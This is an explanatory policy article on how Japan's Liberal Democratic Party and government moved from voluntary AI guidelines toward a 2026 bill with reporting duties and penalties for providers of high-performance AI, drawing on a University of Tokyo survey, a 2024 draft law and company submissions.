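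In his University of Tokyo study, Ogawa asked more specific questions. He held group discussions with 12 citizens in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and interviewed ten large companies and three medical start-ups in early 2023. He then ran an online survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 69, matched to the census by sex, age and region, which excluded anyone who had never heard of AI. NEC, a Japanese technology company, supported the research and was one of the companies interviewed, though its staff did not sit in on the interviews with the other large companies.

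About 72 percent of the survey respondents thought AI would improve life, and fewer than 5 percent leaned towards the view that it would bring anxiety. Even so, 55 percent leaned towards firm regulation and monitoring by the government or industry bodies, while 12 percent preferred to leave matters to companies. The rest chose neither side.

Ogawa also asked about 16 safeguards, such as fair training data and the reporting of serious accidents, for AI used in hiring, lending, cancer diagnosis and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The answers were similar across the four uses:

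| How to secure the safeguard | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A law with sanctions | 20–30% |
| Government guidelines | About 40% |
| Industry guidelines | About 20% |
| Each company's own rules | Under 10% |
| No regulation | Under 10% |

Government guidelines were the most popular choice in the survey, which fits the LDP's approach, but very few people trusted companies to set their own rules. When Ogawa asked why regulation was necessary, around 40 percent said that companies would not comply without it. Their opinion is the opposite of Yoshinaga's, though it doesn't show how companies actually behave.

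The companies in Ogawa's study were less opposed to binding rules than their public statements suggest. Six worried that strong legal regulation could hold back innovation, but seven supported rules proportionate to risk, and three thought rules could encourage new technology. Yet when the government consulted on the AI Guidelines for Business, Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, SoftBank and the electronics industry association all endorsed their non-binding form. Most of the large companies in the study belong to a committee of that association.

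Ogawa suggests two explanations. The guidelines cover the accuracy of AI systems, which companies particularly did not want in a statute because accuracy is hard to define. The interviews were also anonymous, so employees may have admitted things their companies would not put in a public comment for fear of inviting unfavourable laws. Thirteen companies are too few to represent Japanese business, but if the second explanation is right, policymakers who rely on formal consultations will overestimate opposition to binding rules.

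Ogawa would use both hard and soft law. Statutes would ban clearly illegitimate uses and might require companies to keep the records that investigators need after something goes wrong. Guidelines would cover accuracy, where the right standard varies by product. He also wants a more open process for writing both. Yoshinaga sees the variety of people who helped draft the AI Guidelines for Business as one of the model's strengths, but Ogawa found that the government had not made clear how they took part.

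## How far have Shiozaki and the party moved towards binding rules?

Advisers to the LDP's AI team proposed binding rules for AI developers in February 2024, before the government had issued its voluntary guidelines. The government chose a law without penalties in 2025. In May 2026 the party asked the government to consider penalties, and by the end of November a government panel had outlined a bill that includes them.

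### The 2024 draft law

Five members of the working group under the LDP's project team wrote the draft law, a set of slides titled *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). Four of them (Tonomura, Okada, Maruta and Koyano) were lawyers, and the fifth, Ikegai, was a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. Shiozaki's name does not appear, and his work on the project team doesn't show that he helped with the draft or agreed with it. The five wrote as volunteers, so the draft did not commit the party either.

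They pointed out that the EU, the United States and China were all moving towards binding rules for frontier models, while Japan relied mainly on guidelines. They described two ways that relying on guidelines could fail. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government can't find out how the company trained the model or keeps it secure. In the other, something goes wrong at a large American developer that usually shares information voluntarily. The developer deals first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it, and Japan doesn't get enough information in time to limit the damage.

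Under the draft, the government would designate certain developers of large foundation models, the general models on which other companies build products. Each designated developer would have to make arrangements for seven things:

- testing by its own staff and outsiders in especially risky areas;
- sharing information about risks with other companies and the government;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft;
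- helping outsiders find and report weaknesses;
- telling users when they are dealing with generative AI;
- publishing what its AI can and cannot do;
- research on the risks of AI to society.

The drafters took this list almost unchanged from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made in the United States. For those companies, the main change would have been that Japan could check whether they kept their promises and punish them if they did not.

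The law would have stated the duties in general terms and left companies or industry bodies to write the detailed standards. Developers would report regularly to the government or to a body such as AISI. The government would publish its assessment and could ask for corrections. After an incident or breach, it could demand further reports and inspect the developer's premises. A developer that broke its reporting duty or defied an order would face financial or criminal penalties. The drafters left open how large the penalties should be, how to measure a model's scale, and whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

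### Why the 2025 Act had no penalties

For a few months the government seemed to be considering something similar. In May 2024 its AI strategy team produced a paper, *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), with sections on when to apply hard law and how to treat developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. An expert study group began discussing the subject in July. It met seven times, heard from 15 researchers, companies and others, and consulted the public.

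The result was the interim report of 4 February 2025. Its official summary lists the main elements of the later AI Promotion Act, including a national strategy, guidelines and state investigations followed by advice. Unlike the 2024 draft, the Act did not designate developers, require safety reports or impose penalties.

Events in Washington probably explain only part of this change. The study group published a draft of its report for comment before President Trump revoked the American executive order on AI, though Japanese officials may have expected the repeal because he had promised it during his campaign. The economic motive is better documented, because the official summary cites the same lag in AI that the government used to justify its bill.

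Of the five people who wrote the 2024 draft law, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025) lists Okada as a member of the government's AI Strategy Council, and Ikegai and Tonomura as members of the study group. These three may have accepted a weaker law as a first step or failed to persuade the other members.

The LDP subcommittee later described the 2024 draft as the foundation of the Act. This overstates the draft's influence, because the Act kept its support for research, skills and the use of AI but dropped nearly all of its obligations. The experts left room for more obligations by recommending that the government keep studying the system to prepare for future risks, and the Act has a review clause. In November 2025 a Cabinet Office paper still presented the Act as a model for the world, but within a year the government had begun to revise it.

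### "Designing trust" in White Paper 2.0

The English edition of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) presents the party's new approach under the heading "From 'More or Less Regulation' to 'Designing Trust'". The subcommittee argued that regulation alone could not make increasingly powerful AI safe, and wanted to combine rules with technical controls and user literacy. Technical controls include testing and auditing models and building in guardrails that block dangerous actions. User literacy means that companies, officials and the public understand what AI can do and how it can go wrong.

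Suppose someone lets an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, do her shopping. The law can settle who pays if the agent orders the wrong thing. A spending limit can keep the loss small, and a user who knows about common frauds is more likely to spot a fake shop. Each measure covers some failures that the others miss.

The specific proposals in White Paper 2.0 are a better guide to how far the party had moved towards binding rules than the phrase "designing trust", which could cover a law with heavy penalties or a law with none.

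The subcommittee gave several reasons for going beyond the 2025 Act. As AI agents begin to sign contracts, make purchases and control machines, their errors can endanger lives and property as well as data. Japan also plans to specialise in robots and in AI for particular industries, which will depend on the safety of the underlying models.

Cyberattacks were the most urgent reason. The subcommittee cited Anthropic's November 2025 announcement that it had detected and stopped a large spying operation in which AI carried out most of the attack by itself. It also cited Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back its Mythos model from general release because the model could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software. Defenders can use the same abilities to repair their systems, but only if they find the flaws before attackers do.

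The subcommittee therefore called for a fundamental change in how Japan makes law. Japanese officials traditionally wait for "legislative facts", evidence of a problem that shows the need for a statute. The subcommittee warned that with AI, this could mean starting work only after a serious accident. It wanted parliament to keep reviewing and updating binding law before serious harm occurs, alongside active use of guidelines.

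Its main proposals for enforcement were:

- **Penalties.** The Cabinet Office should consider more effective measures, including penalties, against "malicious" companies that do not comply with requests under Article 16. In the meantime it should make active use of its present powers.
- **Reporting.** The Cabinet Office should keep studying whether developers and providers of AI that is especially important to society need to report on their safety arrangements. The subcommittee took this idea from the 2024 draft law.
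- **Capacity.** The government should at least double the staff of the office that administers the Act, and strengthen AISI.

The subcommittee had already said in an emergency proposal of December 2025 that it wanted leading developers around the world to ask AISI to evaluate frontier models before release. It also wanted AISI to become better at assessing cybersecurity. The evaluations would still be voluntary, because developers would commission them.

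These proposals were more cautious than the 2024 draft. The volunteers had proposed penalties and reports, but the subcommittee only asked the government to "consider" penalties and to continue studying reports. However, the 2026 paper had the authority of a party body, and it dealt with the weakness that critics had found in Article 16. Okada, Ikegai and Tonomura were again among the outside experts.

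### The November 2026 drafts

The draft of the second AI basic plan and Takaichi's promise to re-examine the Act both date from July 2026, but detailed work on amending the Act began in the autumn. *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that an expert panel met on 26 October and discussed plans for working groups, including one on amending the Act.

Shiozaki opened that group's first meeting two days later as a state minister of the Cabinet Office. According to the official summary, which 日本時事新聞 quotes, he told members that the government would review the whole legal framework, including the Act, and that a "flat" debate about whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. This is close to the language of White Paper 2.0 and is one of the few records of his own words on the subject, but it doesn't show whether he wanted penalties.

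The group's seven members include Okada, Ikegai and Tonomura, as well as a representative of the business federation Keidanren and the chief executive of ABEJA. At the first meeting, members said that Article 16 worked in some respects but not others. It refers to cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, so members questioned whether officials could use it to demand a report when harm was only likely. Others worried that if Japan could not enforce its rules abroad, the rules would burden only domestic companies.

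On 11 November the Cabinet Office presented its first draft. Officials divided AI systems into those above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into "specified" risks and all others. They saw a strong need for binding law only where a high-performance system posed a specified risk. Existing law and guidelines would cover everything else. Regulation would start with companies that provide AI services, since existing statutes already cover much of what users do.

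The outline of 18 November filled in some of the gaps. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the new rules would have five parts:

| Part | What the law would provide |
|---|---|
| Safety | A duty for providers to take measures against the specified risks |
| Reports | Reports after serious harm, and when the government demands information |
| Recommendations and orders | Powers to make a provider improve its safety measures |
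| Penalties | Penalties for breaking the reporting duty or an order |
| AISI | A larger role for the institute |

The specified risks are those in which AI could seriously disrupt society, including cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected behaviour by the AI itself. The hiring software in the earlier example would therefore probably stay under existing employment and privacy law, and the manga artist with a copyright complaint would gain nothing.

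The rules would cover Japanese and foreign providers whose AI was capable enough to play a central part in such harm and had a certain amount of use in Japan. Officials were considering an exemption for low-risk specialised services. They were also reluctant to put the same duties on a company that builds a regulated model into its own product. The outline gives no figure for the performance required, though officials had noted the EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations and California's of 10^26. Some members wanted to measure capabilities as well, because developers will need less computing power to reach the same level in future.

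Officials called the penalties "indirect". A company would face one only if it withheld information or disobeyed the government, not simply because its safety measures were poor. This gives companies a chance to correct mistakes, but a careless provider might face no penalty if it cooperates after an accident.

Six companies had given their views on 11 November, and their published submissions differ. Anthropic's Japanese arm called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. It proposed compulsory incident reports and a risk report every six months. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties before release. It wanted any incident reporting limited to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions asked for protection of trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign services. The outline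 reflects several of these requests, including respect for trade secrets and consistency with foreign rules.

A government panel outlined the bill on 27 November, a month after the working group first met. Shiozaki spoke at a meeting of the working group that day, but *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* has only a photograph of him and does not quote him. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *日本拟修改人工智能法*, relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo that companies that develop and operate high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents.

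*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) is the fullest account in English. It reports proposed fines of up to 100 million yen, about $628,000, and prison terms of up to a year for individuals. Officials could inspect companies and publicly name those that ignored a recommendation or an order, and false reports would also bring a penalty. These details come from a small news site that partly relies on other media, so they need checking against the bill, which the government plans to submit to parliament in 2027.

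### Example: a foreign developer that refuses to answer

Suppose an American company runs a chatbot that millions of people in Japan use. Security researchers warn that criminals can get the chatbot to plan attacks on hospital computers. No hospital has suffered an attack yet. The Cabinet Office asks the company for its safety tests and a description of its safeguards, but the company refuses.

Under the current Act, officials can ask again, offer advice and warn the public. They may be able to name the company, but they can't fine it or order it to hand over the test results. The company could also argue that Article 16 doesn't apply, since nobody's rights have been infringed yet. If criminals attacked a hospital, the police could pursue them under existing criminal law, but that would not give AISI the test results.

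White Paper 2.0 would not by itself change the company's legal position, but if the government adopted its proposal, the refusal could lead to a penalty. The subcommittee did not specify the amount, the procedure or what makes a company "malicious". A company that withheld its tests to protect trade secrets might argue that it was not malicious.

Under the November outline, officials would first have to establish that the chatbot met the thresholds for performance and use in Japan. They could then demand a report while the harm was only a possibility, and refusing would itself be an offence. If the company answered but its safeguards were poor, officials could recommend improvements, then order them, and seek a penalty if the company disobeyed. AISI could assess the safeguards, according to Faisal.

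The company might still refuse. A fine of 100 million yen is tiny for a leading developer and far below the EU's maximum fines. Japan could also find it hard to collect the fine or prosecute anyone if the company had no staff or property in the country. Being named publicly, the risk of prosecution for local managers and the loss of government contracts might matter more than the fine.

### Reversal or "minimum necessary" law?

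Faisal calls the bill a clear break with Japan's light-touch approach. That is true of the government's policy on frontier models, since in 2025 it chose to give itself no power to punish their developers. It is much less true of the LDP's position. The party's 2024 formula already allowed for a few legal duties on models with extremely large risks, and the November outline resembles the 2024 draft law in several ways:

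| | 2024 draft law | November 2026 outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who it binds | Designated developers of large foundation models | Providers of high-performance AI with enough use in Japan |
| Risks | Broad, including effects on society | Cyberattacks, terrorism and unexpected behaviour |
| Reports | Regular, and on demand | After serious harm, and on demand |
| Penalties | For breaking reporting duties or orders | For breaking reporting duties or orders |

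The government's proposal is the narrower of the two in some respects. Officials also wrote in the outline that it would be inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such, or to cover all AI risks in one law. They saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI.

According to the outline, the government had used Article 16 to investigate, and some companies had refused to cooperate. This is the best evidence that the new rules are "necessary" in the party's sense. The 2025 interim report had accepted regulation where voluntary efforts fell short, and these refusals seem to meet that test. But officials did not name the companies or describe the investigations, so outsiders can't judge how serious the refusals were.

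The party's reasoning has changed more than its formula. In 2023 and 2024 it cited the speed of AI development mainly to argue for guidelines, because statutes would fall behind. By 2026 it was also citing that speed to argue for passing statutes sooner. The two positions are compatible if the new statutes contain only lasting duties, such as answering the government's questions. But the party no longer waits for evidence of harm, and that requirement was one of the main limits on how much law it would consider necessary.

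Shiozaki was secretary-general of the subcommittee that asked for penalties to be considered, and was the state minister who opened the government's review. In his recorded remarks, he supports a broad review of the law, but he does not seem to have explained publicly why penalties became necessary or how far they should go.
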